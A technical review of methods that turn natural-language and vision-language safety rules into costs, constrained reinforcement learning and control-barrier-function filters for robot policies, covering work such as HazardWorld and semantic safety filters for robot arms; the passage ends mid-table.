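# Turning language and vision-language judgments into safety constraints for robot policies

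## What it takes to make a spoken safety rule binding on a robot

A semantic constraint is a safety rule for a robot that depends on what the objects around it are and what they are for, as well as where they are. People usually state such rules in words, but a robot's controller works with numbers, so enforcing a rule requires a procedure that turns it into a quantity a computer can evaluate at every moment of the motion. Work on this problem draws on control theory, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and, more recently, large models that process language and images.

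A person might give a kitchen robot two rules: "never touch the blade" and "keep liquids away from electronics". Ordinary collision checking can partly enforce the first. The software compares the shape of the arm with the shapes around it and reports contact, or a distance below some threshold. If someone has marked which part of the knife is the blade, it can report contact with that part. Collision checking doesn't help with the second rule. A robot holding a full cup thirty centimetres above an open laptop touches nothing. The danger is that water can spill and ruin the laptop, which the software can't determine from geometry alone.

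In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people steer a real robot arm by remote control around a laptop and some books. When the arm held a cup of water and had no safeguard, it broke at least one constraint in 59.40% of time steps. Software that enforced only geometric constraints, such as avoiding collisions, reduced this to 41.90%. The same software eliminated violations when the gripper was empty, so the remaining violations came from carrying the water. Adding rules such as "no water above the laptop" eliminated those too. The team counted violations against rules generated by its own system, so this result shows only that the arm obeyed those rules, not that they were the right ones.

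One simple option is to tell the robot the rule. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. A VLA usually builds on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and returns text or a score for how well the two match. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats RT-2, a 2023 system that handled robot actions as extra words in a language model's vocabulary, as the turning point for VLAs. A current example is the Google DeepMind model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced in November.

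A vision-language-action model (VLA) accepts the sentence "keep liquids away from electronics" as readily as any other. But most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, and if no demonstration paired a safety sentence with a changed motion, the sentence may do nothing. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, found that explicit constraints in the prompt can have little effect on the robot's actions. Putting a rule in the prompt therefore doesn't make it binding. That requires expressing the rule as a number and adding a mechanism that acts on that number.

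### Costs, budgets and the multiplier

The number is a cost, with one value per time step. A measured cost comes from quantities such as contact, force or distance, read from sensors or the state of a simulator. A semantic cost represents how far the robot is violating a semantic constraint, and it can come from a hand-written rule, a learned model or a VLM. In the simplest scheme, the cost is 1 at a step where the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to train a VLA in simulated homes.

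The standard way to train against a cost is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The policy $\pi$ should collect as much reward as it can while its total cost stays, on average, within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward over an episode and $J_C$ the expected total cost. Most implementations don't solve this directly. They train the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each round of training they adjust the weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, using the average cost $\hat{J}_C$ that the policy has just incurred:

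$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight moves. Suppose $d = 25$, the budget that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used for simulated driving, and let $\eta = 0.01$ with $\lambda$ starting at 0. Invented costs for five rounds would then give:

| Round | Average cost per episode | Cost minus budget | Multiplier afterwards |
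|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 55 | +30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 40 | +15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 30 | +5 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 0.85 |

The multiplier keeps rising as long as the policy is over budget, even while the cost is falling. A shortcut over the laptop that earns 1 extra unit of reward but adds 2 units of cost is worth +1 at $\lambda = 0$. After the first round it is worth 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, which is still attractive. After the second it is worth 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so training starts to push the policy away from it.

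The budget limits the average cost across episodes. A policy that holds the cup over the laptop for 25 steps in every episode complies with $d = 25$, and so does one that incurs no cost in nine episodes and spends 250 steps over the laptop in the tenth. A budget of $d = 0$, which "never touch the blade" seems to require, makes training harder. Cost can't be negative, so with a zero budget the multiplier can never fall, and a few unlucky contacts early in training affect the policy permanently.

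This kind of training greatly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. On a task where the robot had to find an object and pick it up, Zhang and colleagues' policy averaged a total cost of 8.1 per episode, compared with 43.4 for an earlier method that trained for task success alone, and it succeeded slightly more often (64% against 61%). *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists leftover violations and excessive caution as frequent results of training with a multiplier.

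### Training a policy and filtering its actions

A cost can also be used after training, at run time. A safety filter is a layer between the policy and the motors that changes a proposed action only when that action would break a constraint, without changing the policy itself. *VLSA* (2025) argues for adding a filter on the grounds that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, and nothing in the trained network enforces a boundary once the robot is moving.

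Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive in the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command only if $h$ falls no faster than some limit, and the limit shrinks to zero at the boundary:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h), \qquad \alpha(0) = 0$$

The arm can move freely far from the forbidden region, has to slow down as it gets near, and can't cross into it. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used $\alpha(h) = h^2$ as the normal limit and $h^2/4$ as the cautious one for a cup of water. At $h = 1$, the cautious arm may approach at a quarter of the normal rate. Their filter runs 45 times a second and computes the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones that satisfy all such conditions. A language model identifies the forbidden regions beforehand, so the filter doesn't have to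 wait for it while the arm is moving. The rule about keeping the cup upright is a penalty rather than a hard constraint, because a strict version could leave the filter with no permitted command.

Training and filtering place different requirements on a cost. Training can take place in a simulator, where exact object positions are available, and the cost can arrive late. In common driving simulators, the collision cost is zero until the moment of collision, but training can still attribute it to the earlier steps that led to the collision. A filter needs a cost that rises before a violation, while a safe action still exists, and that can be computed from the robot's own cameras fast enough for the control loop. But a filter can in principle enforce a new rule without retraining the policy.

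*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and keeps adjusting the multiplier from one episode to the next after deployment, without retraining. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but adds that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

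### From the sentence to the motors

Whichever use the cost serves, any method has to complete the same chain:

1. Interpret the sentence. "Liquids" should cover soup, and "away from" needs a direction and a distance.
2. Find the objects: this cup, that laptop.
3. Decide whether the robot is breaking the rule now.
4. Output a number.
5. Act on the number, by changing the policy in training or the next command in a filter.

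*From Words to Safety* (2025), a system for robot navigation, follows this chain almost exactly. One module turns instructions into filled-in constraint templates, another locates the named objects and regions in 3D, and a filter enforces the resulting constraints while keeping the motion close to the original. Other systems combine several links. A VLM judge, which is a VLM given an image and asked whether it shows a violation, covers the first three in one query. Combining the links doesn't remove their errors and probably makes them harder to locate.

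Interpretation can produce unnecessary rules. Brunke and colleagues compared the constraints that GPT-4o wrote with a reference list of over 50. When one prompt asked for all the constraints at once, only 29% of those the model wrote were on the list, and it missed 22% of the list. When it was asked about each object and relation separately, it missed only 1%, but 40% of the constraints it wrote were still surplus. A robot under those rules would be safe, but the surplus constraints would often hinder it.

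Finding the objects a rule refers to fails most plainly when the rule names something that isn't there. Tabbara and colleagues gave a filter constraints of the form "grasp the yellow cube" in scenes where the coloured targets were cylinders. The filter seems to have matched them by colour, and the robot grasped the blocks in the right order in 64% of runs. Such substitution is convenient for stacking blocks, but less so when the rule is about a blade and the nearest match is a spatula. Tabbara and colleagues point out that whether to refuse or take the closest match depends on what the user meant.

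The decision can be wrong even when the words are clear and the object is in plain view. The best of the eleven VLMs in the same study recognised only 56% of the violations in a set of still images.

Errors in the number are harder to notice, because the number may change at the right times for the wrong reason. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined a safety score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption. They scored views from a simulated race car against captions for safe and dangerous driving. The score dropped about twenty steps before a collision, but it mostly measured whether the picture resembled a car on a racetrack, and a car about to crash has often already turned away from the track. The drop was large when obstacles were far away (1.37 standard deviations) and small, perhaps zero, when they were near (0.34). Negating the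 safe captions hardly changed it.

The last link can fail even when the first four are correct. In one experiment, Tabbara and colleagues gave their filter the exact positions of all objects and an explicit code for the rule instead of a sentence, and trained it on true distances. This made the first four links correct by construction, so better language understanding would not have helped. The filter reduced the share of runs in which the arm hit a forbidden object from 76% to 46%, but it also reduced task success from 100% to 60%.

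Preventing a violation requires all five links to work, so moderate error rates compound quickly. If each link worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, all five would work in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of cases. Real failures are surely not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

### Counting a judge's errors

Three rates describe how well a judge or a learned cost model performs. Suppose a camera records ten frames, the cup is over the laptop in frames 4 to 7, and a judge flags frames 5 to 9.

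Failure recall is the share of true violations that the judge flags (three of four, or 75%). The false-alarm rate is the share of safe frames that it flags (two of six, or 33%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (three of five, or 60%). The same terms apply to written rules, where GPT-4o with separate questions had a recall of 99% and a precision of 60%.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If a judge with the same recall and false-alarm rate sees 1,000 frames with only 10 violations, it flags about 7 or 8 of the violations and 330 safe frames, so its precision drops to roughly 2%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a judge that never flags anything would be right in 99% of these frames.

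Missed violations make a budget looser than intended, while false alarms make it tighter. If the judge has a recall of 50% and raises no false alarms, a budget of 25 flagged steps permits about 50 steps that break the rule. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, a policy that never breaks the rule still accumulates about 10 units of cost in a 200-step episode. With a budget of 5, the multiplier then keeps rising, and training can bring it down only by moving the policy towards situations that the judge doesn't flag, whether or not they are safer.

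## Learning to read constraints from text during reinforcement learning

Early work on turning written rules into costs used small simulated worlds. At the start of each episode, an agent received a sentence such as "do not touch the lava" and had to learn both its task and what the sentence prohibited. Three designs published between 2020 and 2024 reduced the hand-written cost code this required and widened the range of rules an agent could follow, but none of them controlled a robot arm.

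### HazardWorld and the map of forbidden cells

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced a benchmark called HazardWorld. In its simpler half, an agent walks around a grid of 13 by 13 cells and sees only the 7 by 7 cells around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Other cells contain lava, water or grass, and the sentence for the episode restricts these in one of three ways:

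- A budgetary constraint limits the number of visits ("You can get in lava, but only once").
- A relational constraint sets a minimum distance ("Always stay 1 step away from lava").
- A sequential constraint starts to apply after some event ("Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass").

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a picture of the grid and the key facts of a rule, such as "lava" and "5 times", and explained the rule to an imagined friend. They wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the part with a simulated robot. The wording varies much more than the meaning. With three hazards and budgets from 0 to 5, the grid has only 18 budgetary rules and at most nine sequential ones. The test sentences were new, but they expressed rules from the same set as in training. A good score therefore shows that an agent can handle new wordings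 of familiar rules, but not whether it could understand a new rule.

The agent, called POLCO, consists of two networks. The interpreter processes the sentence with an LSTM, a network that takes in a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It combines the result with the agent's view and outputs a mask, a 7 by 7 grid with a 1 in each cell that it predicts contains something the rule restricts. A separate part of the interpreter outputs the limit $\hat{h}$, the number of visits the rule allows. For sequential rules, another memory tracks where the agent has been. Under the rule about grass and water, the water cells stay at 0 until the agent has stepped on grass.

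The policy network receives the view, the mask and a second grid that tracks the budget. On every restricted cell, this second grid contains

$$\sum_{t} \hat{c}_t - \hat{h}$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$. If the rule allows five steps on lava and the agent has taken three, the visible lava cells contain 3 − 5 = −2. After six steps they contain +1. To impose several rules at once, the team simply added their masks together.

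In the first of two training stages, an agent moved at random while the simulator's cost function supplied the correct mask and limit for each sentence. In the second, the policy learned from costs supplied by the trained interpreter. Training both networks together would have risked optimising the policy against masks that were still wrong. The team also kept cost separate from reward, because large negative rewards for violations can make an agent stop moving altogether.

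For the test, Yang and colleagues changed the value of the key from 3 to −3, supplied new maps and sentences, and let the policy adapt without a cost signal from the simulator. They compared it with a network that fused the sentence and the view directly into an action, without a mask or a limit. On the grid, POLCO earned more reward and exceeded the limits less in every case. Across the benchmark, it earned up to 11 times the reward and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The factor of 11 is probably so large because the fused network mostly failed to learn the new task.

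The robot experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. The robot had two controls, one for moving and one for turning, and received 109 numbers, including its position and distances to nearby objects. The results were better than the baselines' in most cases. The interpreter only chose which type of object the sentence restricted, instead of drawing a map as before, and passed that label and the limit to the policy. For camera images, the paper proposed filling in the boxes that an object detector draws, but left this to future work.

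The main criticism in later work was that someone had to program a cost function for a rule before the interpreter could learn to read it, which removes much of the benefit of stating rules in words.

### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

By 2024, pre-trained language models offered a way around this. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, computed the cost by comparing two pieces of text:

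1. GPT-3.5 condenses the user's rule into a short statement of what it prohibits.
2. A small pre-trained encoder turns that statement into a vector $h_c$.
3. A program describes the agent's current situation and action in words, using templates, and the same encoder turns the description into a vector $h_o$.
4. The cost is 1 if the two vectors are similar enough, and 0 otherwise.

$$\hat{c} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\|h_c\|\,\|h_o\|} > T$$

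The left side of the inequality is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The threshold $T$ was 0.4 in a HazardWorld grid and 0.55 in SafetyGoal, a simulated navigation task. As an invented example, the rule "do not step on lava" might score 0.7 against "the agent steps on lava" and 0.3 against "the agent steps on grass", so only stepping on lava would incur a cost. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier then weighted the predicted costs during policy training.

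Before using the encoder, the team trained it briefly on pairs of rules, with a target similarity of 1 if both rules prohibited the same thing and 0 if they didn't. This raised failure recall from 86.6% to 98.0% and precision from 87.4% to 89.8%. Condensing the rule also helped. On a map covered in lava except for one winding path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 times without it, while earning similar reward.

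Another experiment shows that the pre-training mattered for predicting costs. Replacing the encoder with an LSTM made cost prediction so poor that training collapsed, but the same LSTM worked well when the simulator supplied the true costs. The LSTM could distinguish one rule from another, which is enough for a policy that learns from correct costs. Judging whether a rule has been violated also requires relating the rule to a description of the scene, which the LSTM didn't learn from the small amount of extra training.

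In some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that their module flagged moves that were risky but allowed, which made the policy more cautious. Such false alarms count against the cost budget, so the lower number of violations isn't evidence that the predicted costs were more accurate.

The approach removes the cost function but still depends on the template program. The program's designer must have decided that lava is worth mentioning, and the program must detect when the agent is standing on it. Detection is a simple lookup in a simulator, but on a robot it is most of the perception problem. Image-based judges avoid the templates by scoring the picture directly, as Tetteh and Fleming did for driving, but they also make errors.

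Similarity is also a doubtful test of violation, because a sentence about obeying a rule can closely resemble one about breaking it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier work, found that similarity alone gave an insufficient understanding of the constraints. They added a yes-or-no question to a language model, Llama 3 8B, and multiplied its answer $v$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) by the similarity:

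$$\hat{c} = v \cdot \text{sim}(h_c, h_o)$$

With a similarity of 0.7, the cost is 0.7 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The model's answer determines whether there is a violation, and similarity only sets the size of the cost. Similarity may not be a sensible way to set it, because a rule that happens to use the same words as the templates will carry a higher cost than an equally serious one phrased differently.

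Lou and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly, without a similarity score. GPT-3.5 gave the worst results of all the variants. GPT-4 was good enough to train a fairly safe policy but did worse than the similarity method. Both models are several generations old, so asking a newer model directly may well work better than the similarity method.

Some later work moved away from robots altogether. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) learned the constraints from good and bad demonstrations. They tested this in a text-based navigation world, but their goal was to make language models safer.

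### Rules that no single frame can reveal

Comparing a rule with only the current situation fails when the violation depends on what happened earlier. The following example, with invented costs, shows a robot's actions under the rule "after touching water, do not touch the lamp".

| Step | Event | True cost | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touches the lamp with a dry gripper | 0 | 0.02 |
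| 2 | Moves to the sink | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Touches water | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Picks up a cloth | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Reaches towards the lamp | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Touches the lamp | 1 | 1.00 |

If drops of water are too small for the camera to detect, steps 1 and 6 look the same. A judge given one frame at a time must treat them alike, so it either raises a false alarm at step 1 or misses the violation at step 6. Even with a perfect judge, the true cost appears only at step 6, and the policy has to learn from many episodes that step 3 made the lamp dangerous.

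*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addressed both difficulties. Its system matches a sentence with a whole trajectory (the sequence of observations and actions so far). A random policy first collected trajectories, and a program then identified the rules each one broke and described them using templates. This produced more than 200 rules, including some about counts, distances and sequences. Some required arithmetic, such as a rule that gives the agent 20 health points and subtracts 3 for lava and 2 for grass.

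Each training trajectory ends at the step $T$ where it first breaks its rule. One network reads the trajectory in order and produces a vector $H_t$ that summarises everything up to step $t$. A language model turns the sentence into a vector $L$. Training then pursues two aims. Across a batch of examples, it raises the similarity between each trajectory and the rules it broke, and lowers the similarity to the others. Within a trajectory, it compares the steps with one another. If $s_t$ is the scaled similarity between $H_t$ and $L$, the share belonging to step $t$ is

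$$p_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{s_k}}$$

and training raises $p_T$ while lowering the rest. In the lamp example, this teaches the network that the summary after step 6 matches the rule and the summary after step 1 doesn't, although the two frames look the same. When the agent is running, the system reports a violation, with a cost of 1, once the similarity passes a threshold.

Before that point, another layer assigns a smaller cost $\hat{c}_t$ to each step. It learns by minimising

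$$\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \hat{c}_t - \hat{C}\Bigr)^2$$

where $\hat{C}$ is a predicted total for the rule. In the table, the costs of the first five steps add up to 0.60, so they would fit a predicted total of 0.60. One of the team's own examples used the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass". The system assigned a relatively large cost to the steps on lava, and small, rising costs as the agent later approached the grass.

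The equation doesn't require such a sensible division, since an equal split across all steps would satisfy it just as well. The system computes $\hat{C}$ from the sentence alone, and training adjusts $\hat{C}$ and the step costs only to match each other, with no labels for either. The evidence that the costs fall on the right steps is a few illustrated cases and the effect on the trained policies.

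That effect was large. The next table shows the share of episodes in which an agent broke its rule under three constrained training methods. Each method was used once with the true cost and once with the predicted cost.

| Training method | Grid, true cost | Grid, predicted cost | Robot navigation, true cost | Robot navigation, predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 26% | 19% |
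| CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 35% | 11% |
| FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 41% | 10% |

An agent that ignored the rules broke them in 88% of grid episodes and 32% of navigation episodes. Two of the three methods trained on the true cost did worse than this agent in navigation, though the results varied a lot between runs. Rewards were almost equal within five of the six pairs, and the predicted cost gave the higher reward in the sixth. The predicted cost imitates the true cost, so its advantage can't come from greater accuracy and most likely comes from the earlier signal. When Dong and colleagues removed the step costs and kept only the violation signal, violations rose in five of the six settings. With PPO-Lagrangian on the grid, they rose from 28% to 56%, close to the 61% for the true cost, so most of the gain in that case came from spreading the cost over time and little from reading the sentence.

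The system detected violations with 98% recall and 81% precision. Together with its 98% accuracy, these figures imply that about 8% of the test pairs were violations and that the false-alarm rate was about 2%.

Assigning a cost to earlier steps also penalizes actions that are allowed. In the lamp example, touching water is allowed but incurs a cost of 0.30, even if the robot never goes near the lamp again. A robot that washes cups would incur this cost every time, and with a tight budget, training could push it away from the sink.

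*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) later provided a firmer basis for assigning blame to individual steps, though without using text. A person or program only accepts or rejects a trajectory, or its opening part. A network estimates the probability that the rule is still unbroken after each step, and the cost of a step is the drop in the logarithm of that probability. If touching water lowers the estimate from 0.98 to 0.80, that step costs $-\ln(0.80/0.98) \approx 0.20$. If touching the lamp lowers it from 0.70 to 0.05, that step costs about 2.64. The costs add up to the negative logarithm of the final probability, which is trained directly on the accept-or-reject label. A step that is also common in accepted trajectories tends to receive little blame, so a cup-washing robot should fare better. However, every new rule needs new labels. In a small trial with a human labeller, the method used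 100 labelled trajectories per training run.

### What each design needed

| | Yang and colleagues | Lou and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A true cost function for the training rules | Pairs of rules marked as same or different, plus a program that describes the scene | A program that matches trajectories with the rules they break |
| Wording | 3,365 crowd-written sentences, tested on new paraphrases | 20 free-form rules per environment | Over 200 rules, generated with templates |
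| What a rule can refer to | Counts, distances, order of events | The current situation | Counts, distances, order of events, arithmetic |
| Environments | Grid, simulated robot navigation | Grid, simulated robot navigation | Two grids, simulated robot navigation |

Over these four years, the hand-written part moved from the cost function to the program that describes what happened. This is progress because one description program can serve many rules. But to make their training data, Dong and colleagues still needed code that could recognise when a trajectory had broken a rule. Among the three, their method covers the widest range of rules, while the crowd-written sentences from 2020 remain the largest test of human wording.

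### The distance to a robot arm

In a grid, lava is a symbol in a known cell, and the agent touches it by occupying that cell. A robot arm has to recognise a lamp from camera images, often with its own gripper blocking the view. The arm can also break a rule through an object it is holding, or by knocking one object into another. The grid agent chooses among four moves, while an arm command typically sets the hand's position, rotation and grip. The simulated robots in these papers moved across a flat floor and did not pick up objects.

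Trajectory length is also a problem. Dong and colleagues used trajectories of up to 200 steps and found that accuracy declined slightly on trajectories that were too long. At 45 commands a second, the rate of the filter Brunke and colleagues used for the cup of water, 200 steps last less than five seconds, but a rule about wet hands may have to hold for several minutes. Recording steps less often would let the same number cover more time, but could miss a brief contact.

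The designs also learn from violations. A random policy walks into lava thousands of times to give the network examples of each rule being broken. Nobody would let a real robot learn to keep water away from laptops this way. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings that contain no violations, or at most 100 unsafe steps. A language model writes a deliberately cautious cost function from the text of the rule, and a learned model of the robot's motion then generates imagined violations to train on. The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, which is still a simple simulated world.

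Two systems from 2026 come closer to manipulation. The filter by Tabbara and colleagues takes a rule and camera images of a simulated arm as input, but its rules follow fixed sentence templates and its training signal is a distance taken from the simulator. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps a library of written constraints for tabletop tasks and adds new ones as it identifies them. A trained model selects the few that apply to the current task and image, and a planner receives them with the instruction. Here the learned step is choosing the relevant rules, whereas the earlier work gave the agent its rule at the start of each episode. However, the system checks plans rather than the arm's motion, so a sound plan to carry a cup around a laptop can still end in a spill if the arm tilts on the way.

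## Checking rules against a 3D map of objects and their relations

A robot can check its motion as well as its plan against a rule if it has a 3D map that records what each object is and where it is. For "Keep water away from the laptop", the robot checks whether the cup is inside a region attached to the object labelled "laptop". This doesn't require collecting examples of violations to train a network, but every check depends on the map being correct.

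### Building the forbidden region

The semantic safety filter of Brunke and colleagues, which kept the cup of water away from the laptop in their remote-control experiment, builds a 3D map of objects before the arm moves. A camera that measures depth as well as colour takes 50 to 200 images of the scene. A segmentation model cuts each image into objects, and the software uses the depth readings to turn each object's pixels into a cloud of 3D points. CLIP turns each cut-out into a vector. The software merges clouds from different views when they match in position and appearance, then gives each object the best-fitting name from a fixed list of 200 categories.

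GPT-4o then receives a short description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one object on the map. It works from these words and not from the images. For a cup of water and a laptop, its answers are:

- Unsafe relation: (laptop, above). The system considers 12 relations, including "under" and "around".
- Behaviour: (laptop, caution), so the arm should approach slowly.
- Rotation: constrained, so the cup should stay upright.

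The team asked about each relation several times and took the majority answer.

"Above the laptop" still needs a shape. The software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. This surface is a superquadric, a family of shapes that runs from ellipsoids to rounded boxes:

$$g = \left(\left|\frac{x}{a_x}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2} + \left|\frac{y}{a_y}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}\right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1} + \left|\frac{z}{a_z}\right|^{2/\epsilon_1}$$

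Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, the $a$ values are half-widths, and the exponents $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the roundness. The value of $g$ is 1 on the surface, lower inside and higher outside, so the filter uses $h = g - 1$ as its control barrier function. An open laptop isn't convex, so the team fitted one shape to the keyboard and another to the screen.

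If the half-width is 0.2 m, the exponents are 1, and the gripper is displaced only along $x$, then an offset of 0.1 m gives $h = (0.1/0.2)^2 - 1 = -0.75$, which is unsafe. An offset of 0.3 m gives $h = (0.3/0.2)^2 - 1 = 1.25$, which is safe. Both points are 0.1 m from the boundary, but their values of $h$ differ in magnitude, so $h$ isn't a distance.

The exponents matter most at the corners. A gripper 0.15 m off-centre in both $x$ and $y$ is still above the corner of a square with a half-width of 0.2 m. The ellipsoid gives $h = 0.125$ there, which counts as safe. Lowering both exponents to 0.5 makes the shape boxier and gives $h = -0.37$.

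### Slowing down and correcting the command

The CBF condition limits how fast $h$ may fall, which in this example limits the approach speed. At an offset of 0.3 m, $h$ falls at a rate of $2x/a_x^2 = 15$ per metre of approach. The normal limit of $h^2 = 1.56$ per second therefore allows about 10 cm/s, and the cautious limit of $h^2/4$ allows about 2.6 cm/s.

| Offset from centre | $h$ | Fastest approach, normal ($h^2$) | Fastest approach, cautious ($h^2/4$) |
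|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 3.00 | 45 cm/s | 11 cm/s |
| 0.30 m | 1.25 | 10 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.56 | 2.5 cm/s | 0.6 cm/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The language model's answer normally determines the caution level, but Brunke and colleagues set the level by hand for the demonstration comparing the two limits.

All the limits enter one optimisation problem, which the filter solves at every control step:

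$$\min_{u} \; \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 + w_{\text{rot}}^{\top} L_{\text{rot}}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_k(u) \ge -\alpha_k(h_k) \;\text{ for every } k$$

The vector $u$ contains the velocities of the seven joints, and $u_{\text{cmd}}$ contains the velocities commanded by the operator or policy. The index $k$ runs over the semantic regions, the physical obstacles, the arm's own links and the joint limits. Each $\dot{h}_k$ is linear in $u$ and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves in milliseconds. If the operator pushes the cup straight at the laptop at 20 cm/s from an offset of 0.3 m, the filter slows the arm to roughly 10 cm/s. Because the program enforces the semantic and geometric limits together, the filter can't avoid the laptop by steering the arm into a pile of books.

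The term $L_{\text{rot}}$ softens the rule about keeping the cup upright into a penalty on turning fast and on turning away from the orientation at pick-up. In one scene, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge, for which the penalty was switched off. A strong enough command can still tilt the cup, because the penalty only discourages rotation.

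### What zero violations means

People steered the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. The table gives the average share of time steps in which at least one constraint was broken.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
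| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% |

With the semantic filter, all eight figures were 0%. The geometric filter barely helped with the lit candle near balloons, where the danger has little to do with contact. It was enough on its own for the cup near the balloons and paper towel, presumably because no semantic rule applied there or nobody broke one.

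The generated rules also defined what counted as a violation, so these figures can't reveal a missing rule. If GPT-4o had left out "no water above the power strip", the filter would have let the cup pass over the strip, and the count would have stayed at zero. The zeros do show that the geometry and the optimisation kept the arm out of the regions they were given.

In the test of the rules themselves against the reference list of over 50 constraints, separate prompts raised GPT-4o's precision from 29% to 60% and its recall from 78% to 99%. If the list had exactly 50 constraints, GPT-4o would have gone from about 134 rules that covered 39 of them to about 83 rules that covered nearly all of them. But the team adjusted the final prompt on this same dataset until it was accurate enough, so 99% recall is probably optimistic for a new kitchen. A fairer test would ask people who hadn't seen the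 generated rules to mark the unsafe moments in recordings.

The surplus rules did little harm in a small user study on carrying a bottle. Participants completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove.

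### Showing the model the scene and the task

Because the language model receives only object names, it can't account for anything the names leave out. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and instead gives a vision-language model the image and the task. The model first decides whether to reject the task. For example, no forbidden region can make it safe to put a metal cup in a microwave, because the danger doesn't depend on the arm's path. If the model accepts the task, it returns hazards such as (cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above), choosing among five relations.

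Their system also drops the fitted shapes. It extends the laptop's points upward, counts them in a grid of small cubes and smooths the counts into a density $\rho$. The filter then uses

$$\Gamma = 1 + \frac{\ln(\rho_{\text{ref}} / \rho)}{\kappa}$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the density on the surface of the region and $\kappa$ sets how far its influence reaches. Like $g$, $\Gamma$ is 1 on the surface and lower inside, but it can follow an L-shaped laptop without anyone splitting the laptop into parts.

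The earlier filter checked whether one point at the gripper was outside the unsafe region, while this one checks the corners and faces of a box around the held object. In the worked example, a gripper 0.25 m from the laptop's centre is safe, with $h = 0.56$. If it holds a tray that extends 10 cm towards the laptop, the tray's edge is 0.15 m from the centre, which is unsafe, with $h = -0.44$.

To choose a model, Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared how well seven detected hazards. Each model answered once from an ordinary prompt and once by calling predefined safety functions, which restrict the form of the answer. Four of the models are shown here.

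| Model | Missed hazards, prompt | Missed hazards, functions | Safe tasks rejected, prompt | Safe tasks rejected, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
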